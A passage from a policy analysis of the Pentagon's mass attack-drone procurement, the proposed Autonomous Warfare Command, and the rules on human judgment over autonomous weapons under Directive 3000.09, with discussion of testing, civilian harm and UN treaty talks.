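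Adapting quickly also conflicts with producing in bulk. If 20 battalions buy 20 different radios, a factory with an order for 14,000 drones cannot build one standard model, and one battalion's controllers may not work with another's drones. Somebody has to decide which local changes become standard, and that may be the most useful thing a central command could do. If the command were slow to decide, a new backlog would form there.

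The Pentagon has tried similar ideas before. Earlier in 2026 Hegseth announced Swarm Forge, which also paired combat units with technology companies (Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*). Evangelista, Teeter and Panter (2026) report in *Lessons for Pentagon Procurement from the Special Operations Enterprise* that drone buyers have also been studying special operations forces. Dumbacher and Horowitz, in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, supported Hegseth's wider push for speed but warned that it could face the bureaucratic obstacles that had stopped earlier reforms.

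Less central control also makes waste harder to spot. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that former defence officials told The Intercept the plans for AutoWarCom were ripe for waste, fraud and abuse. This is a prediction, since the command hasn't bought anything yet, but the risk is real. A battalion commander who works with one company's engineers every day will find it hard to judge that company's product impartially, and auditors can check one $100 million contract much more easily than a thousand purchases of $100,000.

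### Fighting with drones by the thousand

Buying drones in these numbers would change how ordinary units train, move and defend themselves. The first change is in the accounting. An Army unit usually signs for an aircraft by serial number, and if it disappears, officers may investigate who should pay, so a commander has good reason to leave the drone in its case. The 2025 memorandum that made small drones consumables should remove that reason.

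Treating drones as ammunition also means rationing them as the Army rations shells. Planners estimate how many shells a unit will need each day, and if there are too few, commanders limit the unit to fewer. If 30 battalions each fired 100 drones a day, they would use 90,000 a month, and the entire planned output of Drone Dominance, 340,000 drones, would last less than four months.

Drones would be easier to move than shells. If a drone weighs 10 kilograms with its battery, warhead and packaging, a battalion's 100 drones weigh one tonne, about as much as 20 artillery shells. But drones are bulky and fragile, and their batteries need charging. One solution is already in use at Fort Bragg, an Army base in North Carolina: a trailer-mounted container called a "Bee Hive", which holds stacks of drones from Perennial Autonomy.

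Finding enough pilots is harder. A typical infantry battalion has 27 rifle squads, so two pilots for every squad in 100 battalions would come to 5,400, and many would leave or change jobs within a few years. At 200,000 training drones a year, the low end of Metz's estimate, each pilot could use up about 37 a year, or three a month. That much practice is reasonable because hit rates in Ukraine depend heavily on the pilot.

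The services have begun setting up drone schools. The Marine Corps formed an attack drone team in early 2025 to develop tactics and teach them to other units. In August, the Army began a three-week drone course at Fort Rucker, Alabama, which is about two weeks shorter than Ukraine's basic course.

The services have not decided whether to give every squad drones or have specialist units do most of the flying. A squad with its own drone can attack within minutes without asking for help, but a specialist pilot who flies every day will probably hit more often. The Army seems to want both, since Telle's order spreads specialists across many units while the Pentagon still wants drones in every squad.

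The Army had recently ordered an infantry battalion in Europe that specialised in drone warfare to become a traditional one again, according to Associated Press' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026). Lawmakers from both parties asked for an explanation. The Army may have had a sensible reason, such as spreading the battalion's skills to other units, but breaking up an experienced team seems inconsistent with preparing for a drone command.

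#### Crowded airspace

When hundreds of squads can launch drones, the drones can interfere with one another. Two on the same channel can interrupt each other's signals, and gunners have to know whether a quadcopter overhead is friendly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that using drones in large numbers requires software that assigns tasks, keeps aircraft apart and tracks each drone's owner and location. In the first years, commanders could manage with simpler rules, such as reserving a block of airspace or a set of frequencies for each company. That would work with dozens of drones but waste much of the advantage of having thousands.

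The Army also wants to use drones for more than one-way attacks. Its *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) describes drones and ground robots finding targets for artillery, scouting roads for mines, guarding bases and carrying supplies between islands. An infantry company might therefore have several kinds of drone in the air at once, and its one-way attack drones would depend on the others to find targets.

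#### Spreading out and shooting back

American units would face the same weapons. Supply depots and large headquarters are easy to find from the air, so units have to split into smaller groups, hide their radio signals and move often. Dispersal saves lives but makes operations harder. If a brigade spreads from five sites to 30, its trucks have to reach all 30 and risk attack on the road, and its commander needs longer to gather enough troops for an assault.

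Each of those sites also needs some defence against drones. Jammers can bring down friendly drones too, so the pilots and the jamming crew have to train together. The Army has begun to do this. In 2025 General James Mingus, then its vice chief of staff, said its combat training centres had added drones, counter-drone systems and electronic warfare to their large exercises (The Cipher Brief's *Listening to a Top Army Officer and the Secretary of Defense*). He also pointed to a joint school at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, which teaches troops to detect, identify, track and destroy small drones.

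These exercises are a reasonable start, but they took place before units had many attack drones to fire. The 13,440 drones that makers had delivered by late August would give 100 battalions about 134 each. Nobody in the US military has yet had to supply, control and defend against drones on the scale Hegseth described, and much of the doctrine will probably be wrong at first.

### The case for a central command

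Drone warfare changes too fast for five services to learn every lesson separately. If Marines in the Pacific discover that a new jammer defeats their drones, the Army should know within days. But the services have bought different drones with controllers that often don't work together, and nobody has been clearly responsible for ensuring that the drones arrive with pilots, warheads and a plan for using them. A four-star officer could take on that responsibility. The job also needs somebody senior enough to argue for drone money against the people who want ships and fighters.

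Overlap is a problem because many organisations already claim part of the job. DIU runs the Gauntlets, the portfolio office sets standards, a task force in Special Operations Command is responsible for the larger drones, and another joint task force handles defence against small ones. The Navy has its own portfolio office for robotic systems. Before Telle created FASCOM and a new senior buying post, the U.S. Army had set up CPE Mission Autonomy, an office under a brigadier general, to develop autonomous systems. Southern Command also has its own autonomous warfare command.

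AutoWarCom would reduce duplication if it absorbed several of these. If it were added on top of them, a company with a new drone would have to deal with one more headquarters. The plan for a component in each service suggests the second outcome, because it creates up to five new headquarters as well as the joint one.

Hegseth has otherwise been trying to shrink headquarters. In 2025 he told the Army to merge its Futures Command with its training command, saying "we're cutting headquarters" (U.S. Army's *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force*). About a year and a half later, the Army was creating another command with "Futures" in its name. In the speech announcing AutoWarCom, Hegseth also doubled a planned cut in generals and admirals to 20%, or roughly 160 of about 800 posts. The new command will need experienced senior officers just as the services are losing them,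 though Hegseth could argue that he is cutting old posts to make room for more useful ones.

Less senior people will be scarce too. Unless Congress allows the forces to grow, each new drone specialist will have to come from another job, such as driving trucks or firing mortars. Myers listed force structure (the number and types of units) and funding as possible obstacles to the command. AutoWarCom would probably want the best pilots and engineers first, but ordinary battalions need those people as teachers.

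The services are most worried about ownership, and their concern has some merit. If AutoWarCom buys the drones, the Army may treat them as someone else's responsibility and spend its own money on tanks. Yet the drones are useful mainly alongside Army artillery, infantry and supply trucks. The Senate committee proposed handing the work back to the services to address this, but without a date or a test for when the services are ready, a successful command would have a strong incentive to keep it.

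### What earlier commands suggest

Punaro (2026), in *The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon’s new autonomous warfare command*, compares AutoWarCom with the reforms that produced Special Operations Command. He was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee in the years after those reforms passed. The comparison is useful, but Cyber Command is probably a closer match.

| Command | How it began | Power to buy | Who provides its forces |
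|---|---|---|---|
| Special Operations Command | 1986 law, active from April 1987 | Own budget for equipment specific to its missions | Dedicated units from the services |
| Cyber Command | Sub-unified command in 2010, full command in 2018 | At first up to $75 million a year, wider budget control from 2024 | Teams that the services recruit and train |
| Space Command | Presidential order, re-established in August 2019 | Little, because the Space Force buys most equipment | Mainly the Space Force |
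| AutoWarCom | Announced in September 2026 | Hegseth wants "service-like" powers | Planned components in each service |

Congress created Special Operations Command after a failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, in which aircrews and troops from different services had barely trained together. Senior Pentagon leaders resisted, so Congress wrote the command's powers into law, but the command didn't gain full control of its budget until about 1990. By contrast, AutoWarCom's strongest supporter is the defense secretary, and Congress hasn't yet given it any powers.

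The two commands would also buy very different things. The Army pays for a standard helicopter, and Special Operations Command pays for the extra radar or refuelling probe that its crews need. Special Operations Command buys fairly small quantities for experienced people who can put up with an unfinished product and help improve it. That is a good model for trying out a new drone, but a much less useful guide to supplying 100,000 of them to young soldiers who have a few weeks' training and need the drones to work out of the box.

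Special operations forces were already a distinct group before they had a command. Rangers, SEALs and Army Special Forces had their own selection courses and missions, so Congress could put them under one commander without taking much from ordinary infantry battalions. Small attack drones are supposed to go to every squad, so one command could not include all the troops who use them.

Cyber Command had to deal with a fast-changing technology that every service used. It relies on each service to recruit and train its teams. Members of Congress have complained for years that the services do this unevenly, and some want a separate cyber service. AutoWarCom would depend on its components in much the same way. Cyber Command eventually gained special powers, but it took about eight years to become a full combatant command and another six to get wider control of its budget.

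Space Command avoided that dependence because Congress created the Space Force less than four months after the command started work. Even so, the command took more than four years to declare itself fully operational. A drone service would make far less sense, because a drone with a range of 10 kilometres has to travel with the troops it supports, whereas satellites can operate largely apart from the Army and the Navy. The Senate committee was probably right to reject the idea.

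The least encouraging precedent is Joint Forces Command, which the Pentagon created in 1999 to help the services train and experiment together. Congress also gave it limited buying powers. In 2010 Robert Gates, then defense secretary, decided that it added cost and bureaucracy without enough benefit, and the Pentagon closed it the following year. Its job resembled AutoWarCom's more than hunting terrorists or operating satellites does. Drones could help AutoWarCom avoid the same end, because they give it something concrete to deliver and units can tell whether they have received them.

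## Human control over AI-enabled attack drones

People still fly most of the small attack drones the Pentagon has bought, although the proposed command has "autonomous" in its name. Officials want software to do more of the work. West told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March that he wanted to "plow in autonomy" by the second or third contest, so that the Pentagon would have lethal drones fit for any battlefield by 2027. He didn't say which of the pilot's tasks the software would take over.

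### What "AI-enabled" can mean

Makers use the label for several functions, and most of them leave the choice of target to a person.

| Function | What the software does | What a person still decides | Evidence in the drones being bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite signals | Estimates position from the drone's motion or its view of the ground | The target | Unclear for LUCAS, though the Shahed it copies has inertial navigation |
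| Target recognition | Labels objects in the camera picture, such as a truck | Whether to attack | Gauntlet 2 scoring was to favour it, but DIU did not say which winners had it |
| Terminal guidance | Keeps the drone on a chosen target | The target | Neros's Gauntlet 2 drone and the Switchblade 600 |
| Group coordination | Divides up routes and tasks | The mission and the targets | Shield AI has promised it for LUCAS |
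| Autonomous attack | Selects a target and attacks it | When and where to launch | No public evidence |

As of July 2026, there were no reports that the US military had fielded an offensive weapon that chose its own targets, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon had not explicitly denied having any.

A drone's hardware may not show how autonomously it operates. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril that can find and track targets by itself. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack. If the Pentagon buys a drone with target recognition, terminal guidance and group coordination, it will have most of what an autonomous weapon needs. A change in software settings or orders could then remove the requirement for an operator's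 approval.

Russia may have gone further. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a Russian attack drone in use since February 2025, can find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous, but judges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can plan its own route, find its target and choose how to strike it. The V2U probably does some of this, but outsiders can't tell how reliably.

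### Why large numbers favour autonomy

Each FPV drone needs a pilot. CSIS counts three to six people for each successful FPV strike, including someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack.

Suppose a force wants 1,000 drones in the air at once, each for 15 minutes, about as long as Jajcay's sorties in Ukraine took. The last column shows how long an operator could spend on each drone if they divided their time equally.

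| Drones per operator | Operators needed | Operator's time per drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 200 | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 50 | 45 seconds |
| 100 | 10 | 9 seconds |

With one pilot per drone, the attack would need nearly a fifth of the 5,400 pilots that 100 infantry battalions would have if every squad had two. With full crews, it would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. At 100 drones per operator, ten people could supervise the attack, but they could not examine each target properly. Even nine seconds per decision is optimistic, because drones launched together tend to arrive together. If an operator's 100 drones reached their targets within one minute, the operator would have 0.6 seconds for each decision.

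The pressure for autonomy is weaker if the drones don't have to attack at the same time. Fifty pilots each flying four sorties an hour could use up 1,000 drones in five hours, ignoring preparation time. That would be fast enough to attack trucks along a road, but much too slow to stop a fleet of landing craft minutes from a beach. The Pentagon therefore needs many drones per pilot for some missions but could keep one pilot per drone for others.

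Jamming is another reason to make drones autonomous. It brought down nearly a third of the drones in Jajcay's records, and adding pilots would not have saved them. Fibre-optic cable solves the problem at short range but still requires a pilot. Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack that a person has already chosen. The decision is harder when a drone loses its link before anyone has chosen a target, because it must either abandon the mission or search for a target itself. Letting it search would make better use of an expensive drone but would also make it an autonomous weapon.

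### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later launched Replicator, signed the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

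The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and where it is used. A ship's crew under missile attack, for instance, has far less time to decide than a pilot circling a parked truck.

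Officials have described the rule as stricter than it is. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Being in the loop usually means approving each attack. But the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the policy before its 2023 revision, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The revision kept the "appropriate levels" standard. Metz told senators in March that operators were "on the loop" all the time, which usually means that they watch and can step in. With 100 drones per operator, attacks would be carried out very differently depending on whether the operator had to approve each one or only watched and could step in.

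#### Which drones need senior approval

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first, and its acquisition chief joins them for the second.

The amount of review an attack drone gets depends on what its software may do:

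- The directive exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones. An FPV drone that a pilot flies all the way to its target seems to fit.
- With terminal guidance, the same drone would probably count as semi-autonomous. The design and testing rules would apply, but it would not need senior approval.
- If it could choose its own target, it would need both approvals.

The directive also exempts some operator-supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. A counter-drone system guarding a base could therefore select its own targets without that review, but an attack drone with the same ability would need it.

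The category of "specific target groups" is the least clear. The Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a swarm that takes 20 minutes to reach such a formation, by which time the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If so, an operator could approve a single "group" and leave the software to choose most of the individual targets. A force with too few operators would be tempted to define its groups broadly.

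Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it doesn't ban any particular weapon. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that four years later, officials would not say which weapons had gone through it. The public can't tell whether the process has ever stopped a weapon.

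An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change enough to take it outside what officials approved. A small correction should not require another review, but an update that lets a radar-attacking drone attack trucks probably should. Frequent software updates, some of them perhaps nightly, will make this rule harder to apply, because somebody has to decide whether each one requires a review.

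### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). By early December there was no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

The memorandum could lead to looser or tighter rules. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", which suggests faster reviews. It also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that it makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI.

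CSIS wants the revised directive to cover targeting software as well as drones. If a program on a command post's computer picks 50 targets and sends a simple drone to each, the program has made the important choice, and a rule that covers only the drone could miss it. The directive will probably also need to mention AutoWarCom. The current text makes the services, Special Operations Command and the Pentagon's agencies responsible for designing and testing these weapons, and AutoWarCom wants the power to buy its own.

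Congress may write some of the rules into law. The NDAA draft that the Senate committee approved in June would keep the "human judgment" standard and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon would also have to keep records of how the weapon selected targets and a central database of failures and near misses. Under the House committee's version, the Pentagon would mostly have to consider such issues when it updated the directive. Neither version had become law by 8 December.

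The Senate's requirements are sensible, but jamming makes one of them hard to meet because an operator can't call off a drone after losing contact with it. Attacking without contact is also a main reason to want autonomy. A drone could carry limits set before launch, such as a time after which it disarms itself. The current directive similarly requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. Otherwise it must stop or ask the operator, and when jamming has cut the link, it must stop.

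### Testing at this pace

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, no matter how the Pentagon buys the weapon. For the small drones, the Gauntlets provide much of that testing. In March, Metz said officials had asked the military operators at Fort Benning whether they would take each drone to war. He also said the Pentagon's counter-drone task force would try to bring down the drones entered in Gauntlet 2, and that lawyers from the general counsel's office were checking compliance with the laws of war at every step.

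The Gauntlet tests are a good way to find out whether soldiers can use a drone and whether it survives jamming, but they are less useful for assessing how target-recognition software behaves around ambulances, civilian cars or friendly troops. DIU published no recognition error rates after Gauntlet 2.

The Pentagon's independent testing office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves test plans for the largest programmes and any others placed under its oversight. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, roughly half its previous staff. The Arms Control Association reports that the fiscal 2027 request would reduce its budget by two-thirds. The Senate draft, however, would give it the job of checking that autonomous weapons work reliably in realistic conditions.

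Other oversight staff are scarce too. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. On 14 October, the day Hegseth promised hundreds of thousands of drones, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six projects had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and three officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project once it was in use.

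Some of the projects were at an early stage, and finding risks is partly a sign that teams are looking for them. The sample is also a tiny share of the more than 300 projects. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because makers will keep changing a drone's software after its first tests.

Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as intended. This argument has some merit, since soldiers without a working drone may die while testers look for rare faults. In a separate review, the GAO reported that programmes had blamed some of their delays on problems found during testing. It recommended more proactive testing, which could catch those problems while they are cheap to fix.

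### Recognition errors and civilian harm

Even accurate software can propose many wrong targets if most of the vehicles it scans are civilian. Suppose a drone searches a road with 100 vehicles, of which five are military. Its software recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 5% of civilian ones for military. On average it would flag about five of each, so half of its proposed targets would be civilian. If 95 of the 100 vehicles were military, only about one proposed target in 360 would be civilian.

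These error rates are invented, but the effect is general. A test on a range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to how the drone would perform in a town. The effect also makes limits on the search area one of the most useful safeguards. An enemy can raise the error rate further with decoys and camouflage.

Public evidence is still too limited to show how often AI-guided attack drones hit the wrong people. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link. Some analysts call this the first use of an autonomous weapon against people, but the manufacturer disputes that description. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, is a clearer case of shared control. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, and software could keep the drones going if the signal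 failed.

Older systems show that a person's approval may not prevent a recognition error. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In the example above, an operator with 20 drones would have less time than that for each drone.

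Bad information can also mislead both people and machines. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility, because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. Better guidance would not have prevented the mistake, since the weapon would still have been sent to the same building. A LUCAS drone sent to stored coordinates could make the same mistake without any AI on board.

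People can also misuse drones they fully control. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators, watching through the cameras, had repeatedly attacked civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region. Human control protects civilians only if the operator has time to look, has good information and intends to obey the law.

### The dispute over limits and a ban

The Pentagon argues that people are already responsible, because a commander who launches an autonomous weapon must follow the laws of war, just as when ordering an artillery barrage. It also argues that a flexible standard can cover both missile defence systems and small drones. Critics reply that it is hard to hold a commander to an undefined standard. The Arms Control Association noted in 2023 that the revised directive still did not define "appropriate". The Pentagon could answer much of this criticism by publishing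 examples of what it considers inappropriate.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, wants firmer limits. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons under human supervision, with limits on their targets and on where and how long they operate. Its main concern is that the person who launches such a weapon doesn't know exactly whom or what it will hit. The laws of war protect soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, but software may not recognise them.

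Gunners choose where an artillery shell lands, even though they often can't see their targets and, as defenders of these weapons point out, a shell can't recognise surrender either. The Red Cross position would permit most of the Pentagon's currently documented purchases, including hand-flown drones and terminal guidance onto a target that a person has picked. It would rule out a small drone that hunted for infantry by itself.

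Campaigners want a treaty because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic asked for an international agreement, new American laws, transparent reviews and few waivers. They also noted that the Pentagon's directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones for years. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, raises a moral objection, warning that heavy reliance on AI reduces people to data points and could make soldiers less sensitive to killing. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to go to war.

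A treaty would be hard to verify, since a permitted drone and a banned one could look identical and run different software. Russia might also ignore it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines made the weapons much less acceptable, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 five European countries bordering Russia decided to leave the treaty because they wanted mines for their defence.

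The strongest arguments for more autonomy concern jamming and the number of drones involved. If Russia or China can send drones that keep fighting without a control link, an American force that relies on pilots could lose many people before it adapted. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and wants the military to experiment in its own exercises now. Such experiments are reasonable, and they don't require letting the weapons choose human targets in a real war. The case for autonomy is much stronger for attacks on warships in open water than for attacks on people in a town. A policy that treated those two missions differently would give commanders most of the military benefit at much less risk to civilians.

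### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the talks had made modest progress but not met their main goals, partly because countries could not agree on a definition.

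In late 2025, more than 150 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further work on the issue of autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so either country could block a text there. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines, but the countries building the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join.

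The convention's expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. A new protocol takes effect six months after 20 countries accept it, so one agreed at that conference could not bind any country before May 2027, and it would apply to the United States only if Washington accepted it. The Pentagon plans to hold Gauntlet 3 in spring 2027.
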